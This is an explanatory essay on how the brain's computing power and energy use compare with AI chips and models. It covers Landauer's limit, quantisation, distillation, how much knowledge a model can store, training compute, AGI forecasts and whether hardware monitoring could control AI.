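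The brain's energy per operation depends on how many operations per second we assume it performs. Lee and Bruck assume 10¹⁸, a thousand times the higher reference value used here, and so give 0.00002 pJ. At the higher reference value of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain would use 0.02 pJ per operation. The HC1 uses about 0.7 pJ, which is within a factor of four of the brain's energy per operation at the lower reference value and 40 times as much at the higher one.

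### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy of some kinds of computing. Erasing a bit leaves a memory cell in one known state where it could have been in either of two. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the cell has to release heat into its surroundings. Landauer's principle gives the minimum heat as kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature:

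- energy to erase one bit: 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules
- bits erased per second on 20 watts: 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

Carlsmith estimates that an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each FLOP erased just one bit. He also gives about 10²¹ for operations on 8-bit numbers, and about 10¹⁹ for multipliers designed like today's, which erase hundreds of bits per multiplication.

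The limit of 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is not strictly a maximum for the computing power needed to match a brain, because it applies to erasing bits and the brain may not compute in anything like FLOPs. In theory, a system can do any amount of computing with very few erasures if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. If the brain did this, a conventional computer might need more FLOP/s than the limit allows to do the same job. Carlsmith thinks this unlikely. Several experts told him that the brain needs far less than the limit, and his other methods suggest the same. But the limit hardly helps even as a rough ceiling, because it is 7 million times the higher reference value.

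### Is the brain close to the limit?

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the practical limit on energy efficiency is much lower than Landauer's and that the brain is already near it. He points out that Landauer's minimum energy applies only to a switch that is infinitely slow or wrong half the time. Fast, reliable switching takes roughly 5 to 50 times as much energy. He then estimates the minimum power needed for the brain's two main jobs.

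The first job is sending signals. Cannell treats a wire as a row of pieces one nanometre long, each of which uses as much energy as one switch to pass on a bit. Sending a bit one millimetre then takes 0.01 to 0.1 pJ, which is consistent with the wires in real chips. At that rate, about a million kilometres of nerve fibre carrying 10 bits a second would use between 0.1 and 1 watt.

The second job is the computing at synapses. Cannell estimates that multiplying to 8-bit precision with noisy electric charges takes about 100,000 charged particles, and that 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ such operations a second would take another 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, so he concludes that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for its size. If he is right, no future chip could do the brain's operations with much less energy than the brain uses.

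His argument about wires drew the most criticism in a contest that offered prizes for checking his work. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* collects the main replies. Byrnes objected that when the voltage rises at one end of a short wire on a chip, it rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. Unlike switches in a chain, the pieces of the wire don't have to copy a bit from one to the next, so Landauer's principle doesn't apply to each nanometre.

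Another entrant, spxtr, worked out a counterexample using 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable:

- signal power put in: 1 watt
- power lost as heat: 0.906 watts
- most information the cable could carry: 160 billion bits per second
- heat per bit per millimetre: about 0.00006 pJ

This is nearly 200 times lower than the bottom of Cannell's range. It shows that his figure isn't a law of physics for all wires, but a cable that thick couldn't fit in a chip or a brain, and tiny wires may not do as well. Spxtr attributed the energy use of real chip wires to engineering constraints. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it, though he still found many of its points about design trade-offs sensible. He described himself as a layman, so the prizes don't settle the question of physics.

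Even if Cannell is right about wires and synapses, he has shown only that the brain performs its operations efficiently, not that its tasks require as many operations as the brain uses. The phone listed in the table uses far more energy per operation than a brain but less energy per word.

Byrnes also doubts that energy matters much. A machine that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, well below the minimum wage where he lives. That argument works for a data centre, but not for a device that runs on a battery. A machine drawing 20 kilowatts would drain a phone battery, which holds about 15 watt-hours, in under three seconds. At 0.64 joules per token, the same battery would last about seven hours of continuous talk.

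## How far can a model be shrunk?

On every chip described so far, a smaller model generates text faster and uses less energy, because the chip fetches fewer bytes for each token. Engineers can shrink a finished model by rounding its parameters or removing some of them. They can also train a small model to imitate a large one, or build a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time.

### Rounding to four bits

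Quantisation replaces each parameter with a small whole number. A group of parameters shares one scale, which turns the whole numbers back into approximate values. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. Suppose the parameters are 0.62, −0.35, 0.08 and −0.91. Dividing the largest, 0.91, by 7 gives a scale of 0.13:

| Original | Divided by 0.13 | Stored as | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|
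| 0.62 | 4.8 | 5 | 0.65 |
| −0.35 | −2.7 | −3 | −0.39 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 |
| −0.91 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.91 |

If all four inputs are 1, the chip now gets −0.52 instead of −0.56. Some of the errors cancel out, and in a real model each sum has thousands of terms. The scale takes 16 bits, which adds only an eighth of a bit per parameter if 128 parameters share it.

*ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) describes this kind of rounding as close to lossless above three bits per parameter, but small models can lose more. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two standard ways of rounding Qwen2.5 1.5B from 16 bits to 4. The model's average score fell from 55.7 to about 52 with one method and 51 with the other, and its grade-school maths score fell from 57 to 51.

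One possible reason is that this model had a great deal of training for its size, 18 trillion tokens, or 12,000 for each parameter. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) fitted a formula to the damage that rounding does:

- added error = C × (Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits kept for each parameter. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The damage therefore grows with training data and shrinks with model size, and each extra bit cuts it by the same factor. According to the paper, more training packs more information into the parameters, so an error of the same size destroys more of it. With enough data and few enough bits, further training makes the rounded model worse. This matters for phones because their models are small, heavily trained and most in need of rounding.

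*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes that more training data is the cause. Developers usually adjust the parameters in smaller and smaller steps towards the end of training, and the damage from rounding rose sharply at that point, however much data the model had seen. If the shrinking steps are the main cause, developers could reduce the damage by changing the schedule for step sizes, without training on less data.

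### Two bits or fewer

In a ternary model, each parameter is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. Choosing among three values takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. BitNet, a method from Microsoft, uses the parameters' average size as the scale. For the four parameters above, the scale is 0.49, and they become 0.49, −0.49, 0 and −0.49. The last one was −0.91, so its error is 0.42, almost as large as the scale.

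Errors this large make a finished model perform badly, so BitNet rounds the parameters during training. The training program keeps a precise copy of every parameter, rounds it whenever the model processes text, and then adjusts the precise copy to reduce the model's mistakes. These adjustments gradually make the parameters compensate for one another's rounding, and the developers don't need the precise copy after training. The arithmetic is also simpler, since multiplying by −1, 0 or 1 only means subtracting, skipping or adding.

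In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), a ternary model with 3 billion parameters matched an ordinary one of the same size, using less than a third of the memory. The 2-billion-parameter version that Ma and colleagues released in 2025 takes up 0.4 GB, compared with 2.6 GB for Qwen2.5 1.5B at 16 bits, with both figures excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers. Its average benchmark score was 55.0, compared with Qwen's 55.7. It did slightly better at grade-school maths but scored only 53% on the MMLU exam, compared with Qwen's 60%.

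But developers have to train such a model from scratch, so many convert existing models instead. Early conversions were poor, and BitNet, with 2 billion parameters, beat converted models with 7 and 8 billion. Newer conversions are much better. Sukthanker and Cameron shrank a 14-billion-parameter model from 29.5 GB to 3.74 GB, and its score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, fell only from 97.5 to 94.8. The company PrismML reports that its ternary Bonsai 2 fits 27 billion parameters into 5.95 GB and keeps 98.2% of the original model's average score.

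But benchmark averages can hide serious losses. PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai* used them to call an earlier 8-billion-parameter model, at 1.15 GB, competitive with the leading models of its class. When Sukthanker and Cameron left out various steps of their own method to see what each contributed, the average on seven short-answer benchmarks hardly changed, but the MATH-500 score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 43 to between 28 and 37. Short-answer tests don't check whether a model can get through thousands of tokens of reasoning without a mistake that spoils the rest.

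Sukthanker and Cameron found that popular "2-bit" versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model actually store 2.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter, because they keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes parameters that seem to contribute little. Suppose an artificial neuron has the parameters 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02, and its inputs are 1, 2, 1 and 3:

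- all four parameters: 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.06 = 1.26
- without the two smallest: 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3

The error is only 3%. But if the second input is occasionally 20, the full sum is 0.36 and the pruned one is still 1.3, so pruning can do the most harm in unusual cases. Removing scattered weights also saves little time on chips built to multiply full tables of numbers. Developers therefore often remove whole rows or layers instead. This does more damage, so they train the model further to repair it.

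Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. After "The cat sat on the", the teacher might give "mat" a probability of 60%, "sofa" 30% and "moon" 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. Ordinary training would show the student only the word that came next in the text. Distillation shows it all three probabilities, which carry more information. To measure the mismatch, the training program multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by the logarithm of one over the student's:

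- the student now: 0.6 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.32 + 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 1.42 bits
- a student that matches exactly: 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.30 bits

Training adjusts the student's parameters to close this gap. Tesla used distillation to fit its newer driving software onto HW3.

Neither pruning nor distillation reliably gives the best model for its size. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made using both methods, averaged 45, and Google's distilled Gemma 3 1B averaged 44. Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 55, though it is also about 50% larger. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) accounted for size and found that pruned and distilled models usually performed worse for their size than the models they came from.

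Distillation has worked better for reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning written by its much larger R1. According to the research group Epoch AI, the distilled model scored 62% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for Qwen's own 32-billion-parameter model from a few months before. Some of that gain comes from extra computation, because the distilled model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Distillation also requires training the larger model first.

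### Idle experts still take up memory

Suppose a layer in a mixture-of-experts model has eight experts, which are blocks of 100 million parameters each, and a small network picks two of them for each token. The chip does 400 million operations per token instead of 1.6 billion. But the network may pick a different pair for the next token, so all 800 million parameters have to stay in memory.

The idle parameters contribute mainly by storing knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,311 factual questions, from easy to very obscure. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while the number used for each token explained only 41%.

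Li also used the scores to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret. The estimates are about 3.5 trillion parameters for Claude Fable 5 and 4.7 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and either could be wrong by a factor of three. If these models use 3% of their parameters for each token, as DeepSeek V4 Pro does, each needs 2 to 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s to write 10 tokens a second. That is about a fortieth of the lower reference value for the brain. Yet even at 4 bits per parameter, each model would take up around 2,000 GB, as much memory as 200 phones have.

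Developers can combine the two approaches. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) lists Maple, a ternary mixture that uses about a billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time. At 1.58 bits each, the parameters take up about 4 GB, so they would fit in a phone, and the chip would have to fetch only about 0.2 GB for each token.

### How many facts fit in a billion parameters?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, university, employer and other details. Because these were random, a model could answer questions about them only if it had stored them. Models of many sizes and designs all levelled off at about 2 bits of stored knowledge per parameter.

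The size of a fact in bits depends on how many alternatives there are:

- birth date, 67,200 possibilities: 16.0 bits
- birth city, 200: 7.6 bits
- university, 300: 8.2 bits
- subject studied, 100: 6.6 bits
- employer, 263: 8.0 bits

That makes about 47 bits for five facts, or about 9 bits each. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also puts the founding year of an institution at about 9 bits. If we round up to 10 bits to allow for storing each fact's subject, a model with a billion parameters could hold the following numbers of facts.

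| Experiment | Bits per parameter | Facts in a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 360 million |
| Invented people, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 200 million |
| Invented people, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 100 million |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 | 80 million |
| Invented people, 1,000 times, then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 70 million |

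The highest figure comes from *How much do language models memorize?* by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025). They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how much each model had memorised from how well it predicted the strings. Their figure may be higher because reciting a string is easier than answering questions about its contents. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method and got only about 0.8 bits, so the result also depends on the set-up.

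A real model holds fewer facts, because it also needs parameters for grammar and reasoning, and much of its training text is junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the model's capacity for facts it had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. At that rate, a billion parameters would hold about 5 million facts. When they marked the useful text with a special token, capacity fell only by a factor of two.

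These measurements can also be used to estimate how large a model must be to store as much knowledge as a person has. Byrnes guessed that someone's knowledge of the subjects that language models cover would take up about 1 GB, or 8 billion bits. Storing that at 2 bits per parameter would take 4 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each parameter to 8 bits lost none of the stored knowledge, so the model would take up 4 GB and fit on a phone.

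At 4 bits the same knowledge would need 11 billion parameters and 5.7 GB, so rounding a completely full model to 4 bits wastes memory. Most models probably aren't full, since Qwen2.5 1.5B lost only two or three points on MMLU when rounded to 4 bits. Precision above 16 bits adds little capacity. Morris and colleagues found that going from 16 bits to 32 raised it only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) describes the same pattern with a formula in which lower precision acts like having fewer parameters, and each added bit helps less than the one before.

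### Reasoning shrinks better than knowledge

Smaller models have improved much faster at some things than at others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared models released at different times and estimated how much scores rose each year among models of the same size.

| Test | Points gained per year at the same size |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 10 |
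| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7 |
| Li's factual questions | 1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.4 |

The last two figures are too small to distinguish from zero. A model ten times larger scored about 16 points higher on Li's questions, regardless of release date. Hidden reasoning added only about 2 points on average, because a model can't work out a fact such as when an obscure museum opened. But a good method of solving equations works on every equation, so a model can replace many memorised examples with one method.

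The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because developers tune their models to well-known tests such as GPQA Diamond, which makes progress there look faster, and the SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models. But among short-answer tests, extreme rounding also lowers scores most on those that test knowledge. *Scaling Post-Training Ternarisation to Qwen3-8B* (2026) converted an 8-billion-parameter model to ternary, and its score fell from 86 to 84 on yes-or-no questions about a passage it could read, but from 76 to 61 on MMLU, a knowledge test. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, found the same in a much smaller model, which kept much of its common sense but lost specialist facts.

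How much accuracy a model loses also depends a lot on the method used to shrink it. In *RoleQ* (2026), one method reduced an 8-billion-parameter model to about 2.2 bits per parameter while lowering its MMLU score from 77 to 68. Several other methods lowered the score to between 26 and 35, close to the 25 expected from guessing. Sukthanker and Cameron's MATH-500 results show that rounding can also harm long reasoning, even though reasoning needs fewer parameters than it used to.

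### Can a small model look things up?

A model that can search for facts doesn't have to store them all. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 27 GB of text, which fits in many phones' storage but not in their working memory. To use it, the phone would find a relevant page and add it to the model's input. A billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹² operations to read 1,000 tokens, which a recent phone can do in a fraction of a second. Searching helps most on obscure subjects, where small models are weakest. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which searching succeeded on such subjects where the models' own memory failed.

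However, searching can't replace all stored knowledge. The model has to detect when it lacks a fact, and some small models almost always answer anyway. It also needs enough background to choose a search and understand the page it finds. Someone who mentions Waterloo expects the listener to understand the reference at once, and a model that had to look up every name would be slow and would miss connections between them. So a small model can leave out birth dates and museum openings, but not the common knowledge people take for granted when they talk.

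### How fast have models shrunk?

Xiao and colleagues measured progress by "capability density". They trained a family of reference models, worked out how many parameters that family would need to match a given model's score, and divided this by the model's actual number of parameters. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model therefore has a density of 3. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For instance, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024 matched a 7-billion-parameter one from the previous September.

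The published version of this "densing law" covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls by a factor of 11 each year. But the law describes only the best model at each point in time, on tests that mostly measure reasoning, programming and exam knowledge, and there is no such trend on Li's factual questions.

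Epoch AI found that, in August 2025, models that ran on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled in May 2025 scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024.

Epoch AI warned that the real gap may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. There is some evidence of this for open models in general. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that they trailed closed models by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, which developers can't train for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026.

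Other well-known figures measure training computation or price instead of model size. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about sixfold a year. Their data would also fit anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall, and they left out distilled models. A developer can use such a reduction to train a better large model just as well as to train a small one for longer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, but some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and competition between companies.

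### Is there a floor?

The facts a model stores limit how far it can be shrunk. A hundred million unrelated facts at 10 bits each need at least 125 MB. A model that stores 2 bits of facts in each 8-bit parameter uses 500 MB for them, so better methods could reduce that by at most a factor of four. Rounding parameters to fewer bits also has a limit. Going from 4 bits to 1 saves only a factor of four, and developers can't get below an average of one bit per parameter without removing some parameters or making them share bits.

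Nobody knows of a similar minimum size for skills such as grammar and reasoning. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given result, so researchers usually can't show that a model is as small as possible. They can only try to make a smaller one that works as well.

Past progress doesn't show how far models can be shrunk. If the densing law continued indefinitely, matching the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from April 2025 would take about 6 million parameters three years later, and less than one parameter before 2035. The trend must therefore slow down, but the data don't show when. Early models such as GPT-3 were also easy to improve on because they had little training for their size. Today's small models have had far more, so there may be less room for improvement. Some of the apparent shrinking has also come from replacing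 parameters with longer outputs, and a small model that writes thousands of hidden tokens can do more arithmetic per answer than a large one that replies immediately.

The facts needed for ordinary conversation may still fit in a small memory. Someone who learned one new fact every waking minute for 30 years would know about 10 million facts. At 10 bits each, they would take up 13 MB, slightly less than the 16 MB that a 286 processor can address. But Byrnes may be right that 16 MB is too little for human-equivalent behaviour, because people also know what words mean, how things look and how other people tend to behave. Nobody has measured how many bits that knowledge takes.

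## Does the answer carry over to learning and general intelligence?

The comparisons so far cover only running a finished system. The brain compares much better if we also count the computation needed to learn the skill, because it learns with the same tissue and energy supply that it later uses for talking and driving, while a model that runs on a phone is trained in a data centre.

Over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, a brain performs 10²³ FLOP at the lower reference value of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 10²⁴ at the higher one. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens:

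- 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

That is slightly less than the brain's 30-year total at the higher value and seven times that total at the lower one. Talking uses only 3% to 30% of the brain, and training the model took 2 to 240 times as much computation as that share performs in 30 years. An RTX 4090 gaming card running at its peak rating would need about 275 years to complete the training.

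The training computation per user is small, though, because everyone can use a copy of the same model. Divided among a million users, it comes to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP each, which a brain at the lower value performs in two hours.

Training the best models takes far more computation than the brain performs in 30 years. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP. That limit is 100 times the brain's 30-year total at the higher estimate of the brain's computing power and 1,000 times at the lower one. The strongest models may have used more. Vladimir Nesov noted on LessWrong that "most" does not rule this out for Claude Fable and Mythos, and considered 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.

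| What learns | FLOP | Tokens of language |
|---|---|---|
| Talking's share of the brain, 30 years | 3 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²³ | 2 billion at most |
| Whole brain, 30 years | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 2 billion at most |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 300 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 × 10²³ | 15 trillion |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | unpublished |

These totals also leave out the experiments that come before a training run. Renting enough H100 chips for 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million, at $2 an hour per chip and 40% of peak speed. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that pays for answering customers, but it is so much more than $140 million that it could include a great deal of research.

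### Whose learning counts?

A small model trained by distillation also depends on its teacher's training. DeepSeek's R1, the teacher of several small models, uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than four times the computation used to train Llama 3.1 8B, and three times what a brain does in 30 years at the higher value.

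Human students have teachers too, and nobody adds the teacher's brain to the student's total. By the same reasoning, the brains of the people who wrote most of the training text shouldn't be added to the model's total. Typing 15 trillion tokens at an expert's 120 words a minute would take about 180,000 years, during which a brain at the lower value would perform 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This figure is rough because some of the text is duplicated or machine-written, but it exceeds the computation in most training runs. Both people and models get much of their knowledge from others, which takes less computation than working it out themselves.

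Evolution is harder to account for. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says he thinks the brain has some inherited design that matters, but no more than a small team of programmers could work out by trial and error. He mostly rejects the view that evolution gave the brain so much finely tuned machinery that a person effectively starts with the results of millions of lifetimes of learning. If he is wrong, 30 years of brain activity greatly understates the computation behind human learning.

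### A billion words against trillions

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Someone who heard 2.5 words every second, 16 hours a day, until the age of 20 would have heard about a billion words, or 1.4 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 8B learned from over 10,000 times as many tokens, and the true gap is larger because nobody hears that much speech.

People also learn from sight, touch and the results of their own actions, which the word count leaves out. These probably help, but people who are blind from birth still learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be essential. The comparison also overstates people's advantage in one respect, because a language model learns many languages and far more facts than any person knows.

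In his exchange with Byrnes, Cannell explained the gap as a trade-off between network size and training data. A larger network does more computation on each piece of data and learns more from it. He said the brain resembles a very large network trained on little data, whereas GPT-3 was a smaller network trained on almost a thousand times as much data. He estimated that the brain's language areas do 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP while learning, compared with 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3.

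Some people take this further with the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that training uses computation most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, the ideal training would be 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or about 20 million years of continuous speech. A human life is far too short for that, so people would have to learn from much less data than is ideal for the size of their brains. Byrnes sees "a kernel of truth" in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. He thinks the brain holds much less information than its synapse count suggests, and that its learning method differs too much from a language model's for the rule to apply.

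Byrnes also thinks that different methods can produce similar results. Researchers have found that language models and the brain's language areas respond to text in similar ways, and Cannell takes this as evidence that they do mostly the same computation. Byrnes asks readers to imagine scientists who have never heard of convolutional networks comparing the visual cortex with a cruder type of network. They would find similar features in similar layers and might decide that the two were the same, apart from a puzzling difference in how much data each needs. The brain's data efficiency may therefore be a sign that it uses a better learning method, not just a bigger network.

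Driving shows a similar gap. A teenager can learn to drive with perhaps 50 hours of practice, after years of learning how objects and people move. Waymo's cars still make odd mistakes after 270 million driverless miles.

### Learning on the job

Byrnes compares the computation used for learning with the computation used for working. An engineer who starts work at 20 has used 20 years of brain activity to learn, so the ratio of learning to a year's work is about 20 to 1. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested that for AI the ratio might be "several hundred million" to 1. Byrnes believes Karnofsky extrapolated this from the language models of the time, but has no good explanation for the difference between the two ratios.

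Current models fall between the two. An 8-billion-parameter model writing 10 tokens a second does 5 × 10¹⁸ operations in a year, and its training took about 140,000 times as many. For a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train and needs 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s to write, the ratio of training to a year of writing is about a million to 1. Models at work often write much faster than 10 tokens a second, which lowers the ratio.

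Developers choose a high ratio of training tokens to parameters partly to save money when the model is in use. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on over 1,800 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times what the Chinchilla rule recommends. A larger model could have reached the same quality with less training computation, but it would have cost more to run.

An engineer's brain also keeps learning at work, while a chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Byrnes considers continued learning "absolutely critical" for real general intelligence. An 8-billion-parameter model that adjusted its parameters after every token would do six operations per parameter instead of two, or about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at 10 tokens a second. That is still 200 times less than the lower reference value. Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic, since ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter,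 or 128 GB for this model. Nobody has published a method that lets a model learn a profession from experience as efficiently as a person does, so the computing power needed for such learning is unknown.

### From two tasks to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Success at talking and driving is limited evidence about how much computing AGI needs, because both tasks come with enormous numbers of human examples to imitate. Byrnes thinks people mainly outperform AI at "not knowing how to do a task, and then figuring it out", and neither task tests that ability much.

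Christiano also thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, though how much better was unclear. He found it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow would beat people at science if it were designed for science. By contrast, *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, assumes that AI can do more kinds of work as the computation for training and running it grows. On that assumption, machines first master the tasks that need the least computation, so those tasks are a poor guide to how much the last ones will need.

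Language models are no longer narrow, however. In *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, 吕 (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, worked unsupervised for 48 hours and designed a prototype chip for running AI models. The 4 mm² design has 1.46 million standard logic cells. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so writing 10 tokens a second takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the lower reference value. Ignoring the computation for attention, K3 would have to process about 80 million tokens in 48 hours to match a brain at that value. A busy agent might process that many, but a human engineer would need much longer than 48 hours to design the chip.

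### Would a gaming PC be enough?

Byrnes's forecast goes far beyond what conversational AI and self-driving cars can establish. In January 2023 he gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run human-level AGI at human speed, and an 85% probability that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he meant able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also assumed that researchers had known how to build such a system for about three years and had spent that time making it efficient.

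The forecast rests on his estimates that a brain needs at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and stores at most 10 GB, which he later raised to 100 GB. He also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that he has missed a principle of brain efficiency. He could also be mistaken about memory, there could be problems nobody has thought of, or only a small part of an algorithm could be doing the useful work. Something like the last case happened with language models, which combined attention with other components until a 2017 paper showed that most of those components were unnecessary.

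Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI to need far more computing power than Byrnes estimated. When he wrote, the median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after AGI's first demonstration, or about 3,600 RTX 4090s. Byrnes thought this was too high by a factor of at least 3,000, and speculated that forecasters were assuming no important new algorithms. But he also noted that an AI could meet the Metaculus definition with much less ability than von Neumann had. A huge and inefficient language model might qualify, in which case the two forecasts partly describe different machines.

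The only specific argument Byrnes found there for the high figure came from Anthony Aguirre, who expected evolution to have brought the brain within a factor of a hundred or so of Landauer's limit. Byrnes replied that a nerve fibre spends energy carrying a spike along its length without computing anything, so high energy use doesn't imply a lot of computation. The researcher known as Davidad later argued for about 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that would be 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, close to the Metaculus median.

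Today's strongest systems run on much larger hardware than a gaming PC. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, which would draw nearly 45 kilowatts and cost over 17 million yuan. At an H100's low-precision rating, 64 chips can do about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, not far below the Metaculus median. But such a system serves many people at once. For a single user, an RTX 4090 compares with K3's needs as follows:

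- arithmetic: enough for about 400 tokens a second
- memory bandwidth: enough for about 19 tokens a second at 4 bits per parameter
- memory: 24 GB, when the model takes up 1,400 GB

The card falls short only on memory, by a factor of nearly 60. Anthropic's largest models may need even more. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Claude Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters and uses 800 billion for each token. At 10 tokens a second, such a model would still need only 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about a sixth of the lower reference value.

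So the evidence since 2023 supports Byrnes on arithmetic but not yet on memory. He could still be right about memory, since his forecast is about future software. In a conference talk, Osman predicted that a model running on a 32 GB graphics card would match GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, within about 18 months (AI Engineer, 2026). That would be a big step, although GLM-5.2 is far less capable than von Neumann was.

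### Can governments watch the hardware?

These numbers matter for policy because many plans for controlling dangerous AI depend on monitoring large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Byrnes cites a report that people had bought 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly for gaming PCs. If each could run a human-level system, inspectors could not realistically find them all.

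One reader objected that regulators could still control training, which takes far more computing than running a model. Byrnes replied that someone would eventually leak a trained model's parameters, and that changing its behaviour with a little further training takes much less computing than training from scratch. If the ratio of computing for training to computing for running is nearer 20 than several hundred million, inspectors would be unable to control even training. A system that needed 20 years of learning on one gaming PC could finish in a month on 240 of them, if the work could be divided among them.

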